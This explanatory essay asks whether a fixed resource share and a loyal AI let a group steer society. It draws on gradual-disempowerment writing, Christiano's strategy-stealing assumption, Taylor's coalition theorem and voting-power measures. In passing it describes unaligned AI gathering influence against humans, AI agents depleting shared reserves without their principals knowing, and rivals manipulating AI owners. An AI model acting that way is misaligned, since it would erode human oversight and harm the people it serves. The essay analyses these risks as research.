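# Keeping a share of resources and steering collective outcomes

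## The question: does a secure share give a say over where society goes?

A person or a country can keep a fixed share of the world's resources and still have little say in what happens to the world as a whole. This matters for much of the writing about advanced AI, which concerns who will decide what society looks like once machines can do most of the work and thinking that people do now. One answer assumes that people will keep control along with their wealth if they own the machines and the machines serve them.

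A simple imaginary society illustrates the difference. It has 100 units of resources, meaning money, land, computing power and other assets whose use the owner can decide later. Ten groups of people hold 10 units each, and the members of each group share common aims and act together. Every group has AI systems that do what the group wants. Each group always holds one tenth of the total, even if the total changes.

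Each group can be sure that no rival will outgrow it or buy it out, and that its AI will not secretly work for someone else. It can save its 10 units or spend them on anything that doesn't need anyone else's agreement, such as houses, a research institute or a monastery. A group that wants to live by old customs can probably do so on its own land and at its own expense.

The group cannot settle other matters with its 10 units. It cannot be sure how warm the climate will be, because the other nine groups affect it too. Nor can it be sure how fast the technology around it will change or what the common laws will require. It cannot even be sure of having 10 units, because if everybody's resources halve, it will still have a tenth of the total but only 5 units. Agreement among the groups may not help. All ten might want a slower pace of change, yet none of them slows down. To the group, this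 would look much like being the only one that wanted a slower pace, because in both cases it has its tenth and a loyal AI, but change does not slow down.

In these cases, the group lacks the ability to steer, that is, to bring about one outcome for society rather than another, whatever outsiders do. The question is when, if ever, a secure share gives the group that ability.

### Where the question comes from

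The question grew out of a dispute about *gradual disempowerment*, the worry that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this worry in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, AI improves by steps, and firms and governments use it in place of human labour and thinking. This weakens explicit forms of control, such as voting and consumer choice. It also weakens a less noticeable one, since economies and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. Losses in one area lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. They fear that the loss of influence would eventually be effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki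 (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it, and they allow that people might survive and stay prosperous throughout.

One reply accepts that human wages will disappear but denies that humans must lose control as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that its author calls very rough, argues that humans who own capital will by default go on owning it. When human labour earns nothing, income will flow to the owners of capital, and AI systems that serve them can invest it for them. If AI systems came to earn wages of their own, competition might push those wages down to subsistence, because computing power can be expanded quickly. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than half. On this argument, humans keep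 their share of the economy. Those with money remain the customers for culture, and the people at the top of states and AI companies keep their formal powers, with truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. The essay expects most people to lose ground, since only a small fraction of humans own much capital. Its author guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everybody is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A more general version of the reply draws support from the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that any way of gaining long-run influence is open to any group of similar size.

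Opinions still differ widely. In an August 2025 interview that Robert Wiblin summarised, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the 2025 paper, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He argued that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose control. It also discusses a 2025 account by Krook in which people hand over their decisions to systems they never challenge. CBS News covered the worry for general readers in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

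Duvenaud disagrees with the essay about whether people would keep their share and whether keeping it would be enough. Most of the essay's economic argument addresses the first question. On the second, the essay argues that there would be few big players, who would deal with each other repeatedly and have AI to help them coordinate, so they could halt a slide that none of them wanted. That may well be right, but it depends on how owners bargain, and the size of anyone's holdings does not establish it. The example of the ten groups is useful because it settles the first question by stipulating that their shares never change and their AI is loyal, so any trouble that remains must have another source.

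### Five ideas behind the question

The idea behind each group's AI doing "what the group wants" in the example is *intent alignment*. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano explained that an AI is intent aligned with a user if it is trying to do what that user wants it to do. Suppose a woman asks her AI to sell her house for the best price, and it misreads the market and takes a low offer. It still counts as aligned, because it was trying to get her the best price. (In the example of the ten groups, each group's AI is also competent.) But the term describes only the relation between an AI and the person or group it serves. It doesn't cover what the neighbour's AI is trying to do, or what happens when the two AIs meet.

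Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, typically describes such meetings with a table. In this example, two villages fish the same lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. The table gives the season's catch in tonnes, with the first village's catch first.

| | Second village fishes lightly | Second village fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **First village fishes lightly** | 4 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
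| **First village fishes heavily** | 5 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

The first village catches more by fishing heavily, whatever the second does. It gets 5 tonnes rather than 4 if the second fishes lightly, and 2 rather than 1 if the second fishes heavily. The second village faces the same choice, so if each considers only its own catch, both fish heavily and get 2 tonnes. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A village that switched to fishing lightly on its own would catch 1 tonne instead of 2.

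An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other available outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Two tonnes each is not Pareto-efficient, because both villages would rather have four. Four tonnes each is, and so is the lopsided result of five and one, since any move away from it would leave the first village with less. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out waste but still allows unfair outcomes.

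In this example, each village takes exactly half the catch whether both fish lightly or both fish heavily. Somebody who tracked only relative shares would see no difference between the good season and the bad one.

AI agents can run into similar problems. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes agents, run by language models, that draw on a shared reserve. In the paper, a withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand and look harmless, but many withdrawals together deplete the reserve and leave the whole group with worse service later. This resembles the lake but does not by itself show a Nash equilibrium, because an agent might draw too much by failing to look ahead, whereas the villages know the consequences of overfishing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the broader pattern, in which agents act for parties with divergent interests, each rationally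 pursues its own goals, and the result harms them collectively. Human markets have long had the same problem. The paper adds that an AI agent can cause such a failure without the party it acts for asking for it or even knowing.

The fourth idea is a *game with a fixed total*, in which whatever one party gains, the others lose. The usual example is dividing a whole cake. A contest over relative shares is another, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. If one of the ten groups could raise its share from 10 per cent to 13, the other nine would lose 3 percentage points between them. The lake is a different sort of game because the total catch varies from 4 tonnes to 8.

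In a game with a fixed total, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient and none is worse for everyone than another. Anyone who pictures the future purely as a contest over shares is therefore assuming that the kind of loss both villages suffer can't happen.

Finally, some goods benefit people who did not pay for them. The owner of a loaf can keep others from eating it, but a dike protects every house behind it, including one whose owner refused to contribute. The dike is a *shared good*, one from which nobody can be excluded, whether or not they paid. The owner who refused may have sensibly expected the dike to be built without her money, but if all her neighbours reason the same way, it will not be built. Harms such as smoke can be shared in the same way. Much of the usefulness of property comes from being able to exclude other people, and that ability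 does not help with shared goods.

### Fact, logic and values

Part of the answer depends on facts that definitions cannot settle, including whether AI systems will be intent aligned, whether owners will keep what they own when their labour is worth little, and how often groups will reach and keep agreements that all of them want. The evidence on how aligned AI systems behave together is still thin. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites studies in which private communication among AI agents reduced the group's performance, and in which changing the order of interaction altered collective decisions even though the models and prompts stayed the same. It also acknowledges that these studies mean different things by alignment, and that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Since the ten groups are supposed to have perfect loyalty from their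 AI systems, the studies do not rule out the view that better alignment would have fixed the problem.

Some of the facts may be measurable. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) ask whether humans will keep "the capacity to shape collective outcomes". They propose tracking which coalitions can settle a decision, how small the smallest of them are, and who belongs to them. None of these is a measure of wealth, so a society could in principle score badly on all of them without any change in what people own.

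Whether a fixed share and a loyal AI are enough to guarantee the ability to steer is a question of logic, so a single counterexample would show that they aren't. The lake is a small counterexample. Each village has half the catch and could have a flawless AI adviser, but neither can bring about the season of 4 and 4 by its own choice. The lake example doesn't show how many real situations resemble it. Defenders of the reply can add a premise, for instance that the villages' AI representatives will negotiate a limit on fishing and hold both sides to it. The argument may then be valid, but whether the premise is true is a question of fact.

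The rest depends on values, starting with what should count as a loss. In a large society, a single group usually can't steer alone, and most people would not want one to. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition makes lost influence a catastrophe even if everyone is comfortable, but a reader who cares mainly about comfort could find little wrong with such a world. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. It also treats a future in which all humans lose power as much less plausible than one in which most humans lose it to a few, which may not reassure people who expect to be in the majority.

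## The argument that each group can keep its share

The best-known argument that people could keep their share comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano supposes that AI systems with aims of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. He asks whether humans could then expect at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources to end up serving things they like. They might not, because a small holding can outgrow a large one if its owner is better at making it grow. Christiano therefore divides the humans into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, all hundred parties should end up with equal amounts, which would leave humans with 99 per cent of the total.

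The argument depends on that "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI might do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. The group can use different methods. If the AI grows rich by trading shares, for example, the group only needs some way to grow equally rich.

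Christiano calls influence "flexible" if people can decide later what to do with it. He includes the word because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. They have to keep their options open, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips, the stock example of a simple and alien goal, has nothing left to decide. The assumption implies that keeping their options open puts humans at little disadvantage in the contest. It concerns only how much influence each party ends up with, not whether people would use theirs well.

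### A proof from a board game

The name comes from the mathematics of games like chess and go, in which two players take turns and nothing is hidden. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, trace the idea to John Nash and the game of Hex. In Hex, Red and Blue take turns colouring the cells of a board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, and Blue the left to the right. On a full board exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws.

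Nash saw that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could colour any cell, then follow that strategy as if playing second, since the extra cell can only help. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

The proof gives no information about which move wins. Bodwin and Grossman proved that, for a broad family of games that includes Hex, finding a winning first move is in general PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve all of those problems. Some games in the family are easy, but in others a player could be certain that a winning strategy exists and have no practical way to find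 it.

Christiano borrows little more than the idea of using the other side's strategy. In his contest, many parties act at once and compete for shares rather than a win. But a strategy may still exist without anyone finding it. A human group may need very capable AI to work out how to match an unaligned AI's gains, and it can use that AI safely only if the AI is aligned.

### Why only relative weight would matter

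Christiano says he has no clean argument for the assumption, but he offers a rough picture in which it would make sense as a default. In that picture, the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much influence the holders of each set of preferences have.

He thinks present decisions barely affect what is possible. In the very long run, what is possible depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but astronomical events take billions of years, and today's decisions would change the date of settlement by only decades. A fifty-year delay is one twenty-millionth of a billion years.

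He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, because at an inefficient one there is some change that all of them would prefer. He grants that this isn't obvious and mentions bargaining failures as a reason for doubt. If he is right, which efficient outcome they reach depends on the relative weight of their preferences. People's actions now would then affect the long run only by shifting those weights or by causing extinction.

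Both premises are easier to accept for somebody who cares mainly about the very distant future. Fifty years is negligible over the life of a star, but a group that wants its children to grow up in a tolerable climate can't wait that long. The argument also depends heavily on the premise that groups leave inefficient outcomes behind, which already assumes that the two villages stop overfishing their lake.

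People's preferences carry weight today largely because those people control resources, and Christiano thinks that most ways of gathering resources are easy to copy. An aligned AI can make money the same way an unaligned one does and put the proceeds in a different bank account. Some other strategies depend on how many people share a group's values. For example, a group might prefer to work with people who share its values, and its rivals can copy this strategy only if their own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always possible.

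Christiano's hardest case is a parliament with obscure rules, where a skilful manoeuvre advances one set of values and opponents have no equivalent move. He suggests that opponents would need the option of setting up a different parliament that favoured no particular values, but is unsure whether even that would be enough. No money has to change hands in the parliament, so a group could keep all of its 10 units and still find that the common law had changed against its wishes.

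### Taylor's theorem

To get from copying to shares, Christiano relies on a result that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her games, players each choose an action from the same list, and the rules divide a fixed total among them, with no player receiving a negative amount. The games are symmetric, meaning that payoffs depend on which actions players choose and not on who they are, so two players who swap actions also swap payoffs. The division may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, and the result holds whatever that fact is.

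Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy gives the probability of each combination of its members' actions, so it can include deliberate randomness. Taylor asks how much a majority can guarantee itself on average if it knows the minority's policy.

Suppose that the minority has *m* players. The majority divides itself into as many teams of *m* players as it can. Call the number of teams *q*, and let any players left over do as they like. Each team then uses the minority's policy, drawing its actions independently of the other teams. The game now contains *q* + 1 teams with the same policy, one of which is the minority itself. Because the game is symmetric, each team expects the same amount, *v*. The leftover players can't receive less than nothing, so the teams together can't receive more than the whole total, which we can call 1:

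(*q* + 1) × *v* ≤ 1, and therefore *v* ≤ 1/(*q* + 1).

The minority gets *v*. The majority gets everything else, which is at least *q*/(*q* + 1).

In Christiano's example, the minority is one player and the majority is 99, so *q* is 99 and nobody is left over. Each human group copies the AI's policy, so each of the hundred players expects one hundredth, and the humans together expect 99 hundredths. Even a brilliant policy gives the AI no advantage, because the other 99 players use it too.

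The result for the ten groups depends on how many of them are in the minority.

| Groups in the minority | Majority puts in | Teams that can copy the minority (*q*) | Majority can expect at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 units | 9 | 90 units |
| 2 | 80 units | 4 | 80 units |
| 3 | 70 units | 2 | 66.7 units |
| 4 | 60 units | 1 | 50 units |

When the minority's size divides the majority's exactly, the majority is guaranteed its full share. Otherwise, some groups are left over with nobody to copy, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them. For example, six groups facing four can form only one team of four, so the majority is guaranteed only half.

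### How three players can lose to two

A better proof could not raise these figures, because in some games the majority gets exactly the guaranteed amount. A reader pointed this out in the comments on Taylor's post, and a simple game with two colours shows it.

Five players put 20 units each into a pot, making 100. Each then chooses red or blue. The players who chose the less popular colour split the pot equally, and the others get nothing. If all five choose the same colour, each gets 20 units back. The rules are the same for every player and the total never changes, so this is one of Taylor's games.

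Two of the players form a coalition, and one chooses red and the other blue. The remaining three form another coalition. If all three choose blue, the pair's red player is the only red and takes all 100 units. If two choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds, and the reds, one from each coalition, get 50 units each. Swapping the colours gives the same results. So the three players put in 60 units but get back at most 50, even if they can see the pair's choices before making their own.

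Taylor's formula gives the same figure. Three players can form one team of two, so *q* is 1 and the guarantee is one half. Two of the three copy the pair by choosing one colour each, and their team gets as much as the pair does. The third player has to join one of the colours, making it the more popular one, and loses 20 units, half of which go to the pair.

The same strategy works at other sizes if the game has as many colours as the minority has members. The minority puts one member on each colour, so it always has exactly one member on every winning colour. If the winning colours have two backers each, the minority gets half the pot, and if they have three each, it gets a third. With ten groups and four colours, the least popular colour can't have more than two backers, so a minority of four can always get at least half. In a game with 29 players and ten colours, a minority of ten can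 limit the other 19, almost two thirds of the players, to at most half the pot.

In these artificial games, being in a larger group is a disadvantage, which is true of few real contests. But the theorem covers every symmetric game with a fixed total, including these, so guaranteeing a majority more than *q*/(*q* + 1) requires further assumptions about the contest.

### What the theorem takes for granted

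The theorem protects majorities, but each of the ten groups holds only a tenth, so it doesn't show that each group can keep its share. Taylor proved that no general guarantee for a minority is possible. For example, suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the total. Six of the ten groups secretly pick a number at random and all name it. Each player outside those six groups has one chance in a thousand of naming the same number, so the other four groups together expect less than a tenth of a unit out of 100.

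A single group can do just as badly in the colour game. With ten groups and three colours, nine of them can put three groups on each colour. Whichever colour the tenth group chooses then becomes the most popular, and that group loses its whole stake. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) analyse the smallest game of this kind in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*. Three players choose between two options, and the odd one out collects from the other two. If two players agree to choose differently, the third must match one of them and loses every time there is a payment.

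How closely the allies must cooperate depends on the game. In a second version that Buck and colleagues study, the odd one out pays the others. If two allies secretly make the same random choice in each round, the third player loses one unit a round on average. If the allies can only agree on the odds beforehand and must then choose separately, they gain nothing from the alliance. In both versions, all three players break even on average if each chooses at random and nobody forms an alliance. So the symmetry argument gives a small group reason to expect its fair share against rivals who act separately, but not against rivals who join forces.

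Even a majority's guarantee covers only its expected share. If each of the ten groups has one ticket in a lottery for all 100 units, every group's expected share is 10 units, but after the draw nine groups have nothing. The lottery satisfies the theorem without giving the groups stable shares. To argue that shares stay stable, a defender of share preservation also has to claim that gains and losses are small and frequent enough to even out, or that the groups can insure each other.

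Copying also requires knowing what to copy. Taylor points out that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round. Her proof partly solves this problem, because the members of each copying team need to share secrets only with each other, and no team is larger than the minority. But somebody still has to find out the minority's policy. Another major difficulty, in her view, is that the right way to gain resources depends on a group's circumstances. If a rival grows rich by mining lithium on its own land, a group without lithium gains nothing by digging. It would have to copy a more general policy, such as "find out what your land is good for and exploit it", and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to infer such a policy from another party's behaviour.

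Symmetry is a strong condition for similar reasons. In Taylor's games, two players who do the same thing get the same result. Outside those games, one group may get less than another from the same action because it has a worse location or because its members die in an epidemic that wouldn't harm a machine.

The assumption of a fixed total matters most for steering. The fishing villages play a symmetric game without a fixed total. If one village fishes heavily, the other can protect its half of the catch by copying it, but the total catch is smallest when both fish heavily.

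Finally, the players in Taylor's games want nothing except a larger share. They don't care how the others spend theirs or about anything else they have in common, so the theorem doesn't show who would get their way on such matters. It also doesn't determine how a coalition divides its winnings. When the three allies in the colour game split two to one, the ally on the less popular colour receives 50 units and the other two get nothing unless that player shares. Two of the allies could also agree to choose different colours and divide the 50 units between themselves, leaving the third with nothing.

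### Where Christiano expects the assumption to fail

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on, provided that people then look hard at the ways it could fail. The assumption appeals to him because it gives AI alignment a more modest target. Nobody would have to teach an AI what a good future looks like, as long as the AI could gather flexible influence for its users as well as an unaligned AI could gather it for itself.

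He adds that a large coalition of humans can do more than copy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. This power is much closer to steering than anything in the theorem, since the coalition gets the outcome it wants whatever the minority does. But the power belongs to the coalition, so a single group with 10 units shares in it only if enough other groups agree to act, and they may decide to stop that group.

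Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Six of them are mostly ways for some party to gain an advantage that others can't match, or to escape the contest as he describes it:

- AI alignment may prove too hard, so that only those with simple or alien goals can make use of powerful AI. He considers this the most important failure.
- Humans are fragile, and a rival can threaten them with a plague or ruin the ecosystems they live on.
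- Humans are open to manipulation, so a rival can change what a loyal AI does by changing what its owner wants.
- Reckless parties can take profitable risks with the world that cautious ones refuse.
- Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, which would make the effects of influence hard to predict.
- People care about other things than the distant future. If the AI invests everything and humans invest a tenth of what they have, the AI's 1 unit competes with 9.9 human ones, and its share rises from 1 per cent to about 9.

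The other five relate more directly to steering, and some of them could occur without any change in what people own. One is that values drift between generations. A sixteenth-century noble could leave his heirs the whole estate but had no way to make them share his views about the future. Christiano worries about this only moderately, because he is inclined to trust later generations as earlier ones had to trust his. He is more concerned about asymmetric persuasion, in which some ideas, perhaps the simpler ones, are easier to spread than others. This changes what people use their property for without changing who owns it.

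Institutions could also lead society to pursue values that nobody chose. This could happen if it is easier to build an effective organisation around some values than others, perhaps around whatever can be measured in the short term. Christiano thinks institutions are still much weaker than the people in them. He says most of a large company's influence goes into wages and dividends for people who wanted the money anyway. He considers the problem real but less worrying than AI alignment.

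The last two concern how parties deal with each other. Christiano doubts that powerful agents would each take a share of the universe and leave the others alone. They may want to trade, they may care what happens in each other's shares, and some may make threats that a majority cannot copy. He is unsure how serious this is but says it could be "a big deal". Parties may also find it easier to combine if their values are easy to write down. An unaligned AI could join with others of its kind in one efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 equally efficient coalitions to match it. He is more hopeful about this problem, since humans could divide what they produce together, vote to forbid certain uses of it, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence in a few hands. He notes that many of these methods work much better among people who trust each other or want similar things.

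In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two kinds of trouble. In the first, the assumption fails because good values are a handicap, for instance when their holders refuse to lie or when a rival wants only to grow. In the second, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative, as in an arms race. Carlsmith considers the second kind easier in a sense, because everybody would welcome a solution and better technology may help them coordinate. He thinks the first kind most clearly explains why gradual disempowerment could still be frightening after people had solved AI alignment.

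The ten groups' shares never change, so a handicap in the contest for resources no longer threatens them. Arms races and overfished lakes still do, and Carlsmith himself says that coordination is easier to recommend than to achieve. The groups may also simply disagree. If seven want rapid technological change and three want it slow, rapid change may be efficient and come about without anyone acting unfairly. The three groups still keep their 30 units, but they live with a pace of change they didn't want.

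## Share, influence and steering defined

The three groups have lost something other than property. Describing that loss requires four terms that are easy to confuse: absolute holdings, relative share, flexible influence and steering.

A group's *absolute holdings* are the number of units of resources it has. Its *relative share* is its holdings divided by the total held by all groups. The two can move in opposite directions. Each of the ten groups starts with 10 units, which is a share of 10 per cent. If the total grows to 300 and a group's holdings grow only to 20, the group is twice as rich but its share has fallen to 6.7 per cent. If the total shrinks to 40 and the group keeps 5, it has lost half its wealth but its share has risen to 12.5 per cent.

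Christiano gives no unit for *flexible influence*, his term for influence whose use people can decide later. It covers money and computing power, and presumably a good reputation or a seat on an important committee. Nobody knows how to add a reputation to a sum of money, so "10 per cent of the world's flexible influence" is much vaguer than 10 per cent of its land.

*Steering* is a group's ability to bring about one outcome for society rather than another, whatever outsiders do. It can't be counted, because it depends on how the group's actions combine with everyone else's to produce a result. Defining it precisely requires specifying what an outcome is and what it means to secure one.

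### What an outcome contains

An outcome for the ten groups is a list with two parts:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*₁₀ ; *z*₁, *z*₂, …)

The *x*'s are private allotments. The first group gets *x*₁ for its own use, the second gets *x*₂, and so on. The *z*'s are *collective variables*, features of the world that have the same value for everybody. For example, *z*₁ could be the average temperature of the planet, *z*₂ the pace of technological change, and *z*₃ the common law on some matter.

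The first group's share is *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀). The formula contains no *z*, so the shares can be the same whether the world warms by 1.5 degrees or 3.

The boundary between the two parts can blur, since a group can buy air conditioning to suffer less from a hot climate. But a simple test is that a variable is collective if two groups can't have different values of it at the same time. Two groups can live in houses of different sizes, but the planet's average temperature is the same for both.

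### What a coalition can secure

Social choice theory, the study of how people turn separate preferences into joint decisions, describes this kind of ability with an *effectivity function*, which lists the sets of outcomes that each possible coalition can secure. According to *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014), researchers first studied these functions systematically as models of voting systems.

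Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, gives the standard definition. A coalition *C* can secure a set of outcomes *X* if its members have a joint plan that leads to an outcome in *X*, whatever everybody else does:

there is a plan *s* for *C* such that, for every combination of actions *t* by the others, *o*(*s*, *t*) is in *X*.

Here *o* is the rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome. The coalition must choose its plan first, and the plan must work against every response. This requirement is stricter than the one in Taylor's theorem, where the majority already knows the minority's policy and can guarantee itself only an average.

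The definition refers to sets because a coalition can often narrow down the outcome without fixing it. If the first village on the lake fishes lightly, the catches will be either 4 and 4 tonnes or 1 and 5. If it fishes heavily, they will be either 5 and 1 or 2 and 2. The village can guarantee itself at least 2 tonnes by fishing heavily. It can guarantee that the two villages catch at least 6 tonnes between them by fishing lightly, although it may then get only 1 tonne itself. It can't secure 4 and 4 alone, but the two villages acting together can secure any of the four results.

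Wang distinguishes four positions a coalition can hold on a yes-or-no question. It may be able to secure either answer, only "yes", only "no", or neither. If the ten groups must decide whether to replace a common law, their power depends on the rule for replacing it.

| Rule | Coalitions that can secure neither answer | Coalitions that can secure only one | Coalitions that can secure either |
|---|---|---|---|
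| At least six groups must agree | 1 to 4 groups | 5 groups, which can keep the old law | 6 or more groups |
| All ten groups must agree | None | 1 to 9 groups, which can keep the old law | All ten |
| Any one group can replace the law | None | 1 to 9 groups, which can replace it | All ten |

Each group has 10 units under all three rules. The clearest case of steering is being able to secure either answer. A veto gives a group only part of that ability, because the group can preserve the status quo but can't secure a change.

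Wang also discusses Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Neither player alone can ensure that the coins match or that they differ, but together they can ensure either outcome. Similarly, all ten groups together may be able to steer when no single group can.

If a coalition can secure an answer, outsiders can't secure the opposite one. But sometimes neither side can secure an answer. In Matching Pennies, for example, neither player can secure a win. A group can therefore lose the ability to steer without anybody gaining it, whereas a lost share always goes to somebody else.

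### Getting what one wants by luck

The seven groups that wanted rapid change got it. Suppose they won it in a vote that required only six groups. If any one of the seven had abstained or voted for slow change, rapid change would still have won. Each of the seven got what it wanted, but none could have secured it alone.

The political theorist Brian Barry, quoted in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005), defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. In the vote on rapid change, each of the seven groups had a luck of 100 per cent and a decisiveness of zero. Lukes and Haglund give the example that if Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica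 but not more powerful.

Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, argued that luck can be systematic. In his account, owners of capital often get the policies they want without doing anything, because politicians who face elections need the economy to do well. The sociologists Lukes and Haglund object that this makes power look like fate. They argue that owners constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, since a government's chances at the next election depend heavily on what owners do. They also doubt that groups fail to organise only because of their own circumstances. In the United States, for instance, companies that illegally punish workers for trying to form a union face only mild penalties.

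Effectivity settles part of this dispute. Owners have power if they could defeat a hostile policy by moving their investments, even if they never need to. If the policy would survive whatever they did, they are only lucky that politicians favour them. But the definition takes the rules of the game as given, so it can't explain how those rules came to favour owners, which is much of what Lukes and Haglund complain about.

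The difference between having a share and being able to steer can go unnoticed for a long time. A group could live contentedly for a century because the other nine happened to want the same climate and laws. It would find out whether it could steer only when the others wanted something different.

One drawback of effectivity is its strict requirement that a group be able to secure a result whatever others do. A group that would get its way in 99 of 100 likely situations fails this requirement, so it counts the same as a group that never gets its way. For many purposes, it is more useful to know how often a group changes the outcome.

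### The same share with different voting power

Researchers have studied the link between share and influence most thoroughly in voting. Shareholder meetings are a good test of whether a share gives influence, because votes there are proportional to property. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (Kaniovski and Kurz, 2015) mentions these meetings, along with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, as places where votes have different weights.

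Suppose Anna has 49 per cent of a company's votes, Ben has 49 per cent and Carla has 2 per cent. A motion needs more than half the votes to pass. A member of a winning coalition is *critical* if the coalition would lose without that member.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 98 | Both |
| Anna and Carla | 51 | Both |
| Ben and Carla | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | None |

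The *Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power by counting how often that voter is critical and dividing by the total for all voters. Here each shareholder is critical twice and the total is six, so each has an index of one third. Carla has as much voting power as Anna, although Anna has more than 24 times as many votes. Other splits can also give equal power, as in the *Voting Power* example of a council whose members have 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes.

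Now suppose that Anna buys Carla's votes, which gives her 51 per cent. The winning coalitions are Anna alone and Anna with Ben. Anna is critical in both and Ben in neither, so Anna's index is 1 and Ben's is 0. Ben still has 49 per cent of the votes, but his voting power has fallen from a third to zero because of a deal between two other people. If Carla instead keeps her votes but promises always to vote with Anna, nobody's share changes, and Ben still loses every vote on which he and Anna disagree.

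Small shareholders can't count on Carla's luck either. Kaniovski and Kurz describe four voters with 47, 46, 5 and 2 votes, where a motion needs 51 to pass. Any two of the three largest voters can pass it, so those three have equal power. The voter with 2 votes is never critical, so it has no power.

The ten groups have 10 votes each, so they have equal power. If six groups must agree and the other nine vote as if by coin toss, any one group decides the result when exactly five of those nine vote yes, which happens in 126 of 512 cases, or about a quarter of the time. That would be a respectable say for a group with a tenth of the resources.

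But people don't vote by tossing coins. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. The white voters as a group always decide the result, yet the Banzhaf measure gives every voter the same power because it doesn't account for who agrees with whom.

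The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued, roughly, that each white voter must have more power than each black voter because members of a lasting majority can rely on others to act with them. Ingham and Kolodny reply that a voter's power depends on what would happen if that voter alone chose differently. A white voter who turned against white supremacy would be outvoted just as the black voters are. They compare Abizadeh's reasoning to that of a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain reliably follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

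If Ingham and Kolodny are right, a bloc of seven groups can steer even though no group in the bloc has any special power of its own. Whether humans can steer is therefore a separate question from whether a particular group of humans can. In Christiano's example, humans together hold 99 per cent of the resources, but they may never act as a single coalition.

### Recent definitions of control and disempowerment

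Several papers from 2026 give different definitions of what people would lose if they lost control to AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity doesn't control the sunrise, which would happen anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw. The definition excludes luck, much as Barry's does. Achieving goals "reliably" is a less demanding standard than achieving them "whatever others do", and is probably closer to what most people mean by control.

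Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to somebody in particular and exists at a particular level. In their example of a delivery company, the driver controls the truck, but the company chooses the route. Similarly, a group with a secure share may manage its own affairs well while others decide where society is going. The paper also argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough. It leaves to later work the situations in which several parties act strategically, which are the ones effectivity was designed for.

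Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity as a whole. They define meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can delegate a great deal and keep this ability if they can still take decisions back. The paper represents agency as a number between 0 and 1 but offers no way to measure it, and it leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A world in which one government alone could revise everything might therefore score well or badly, depending on how an assessor filled in these details.

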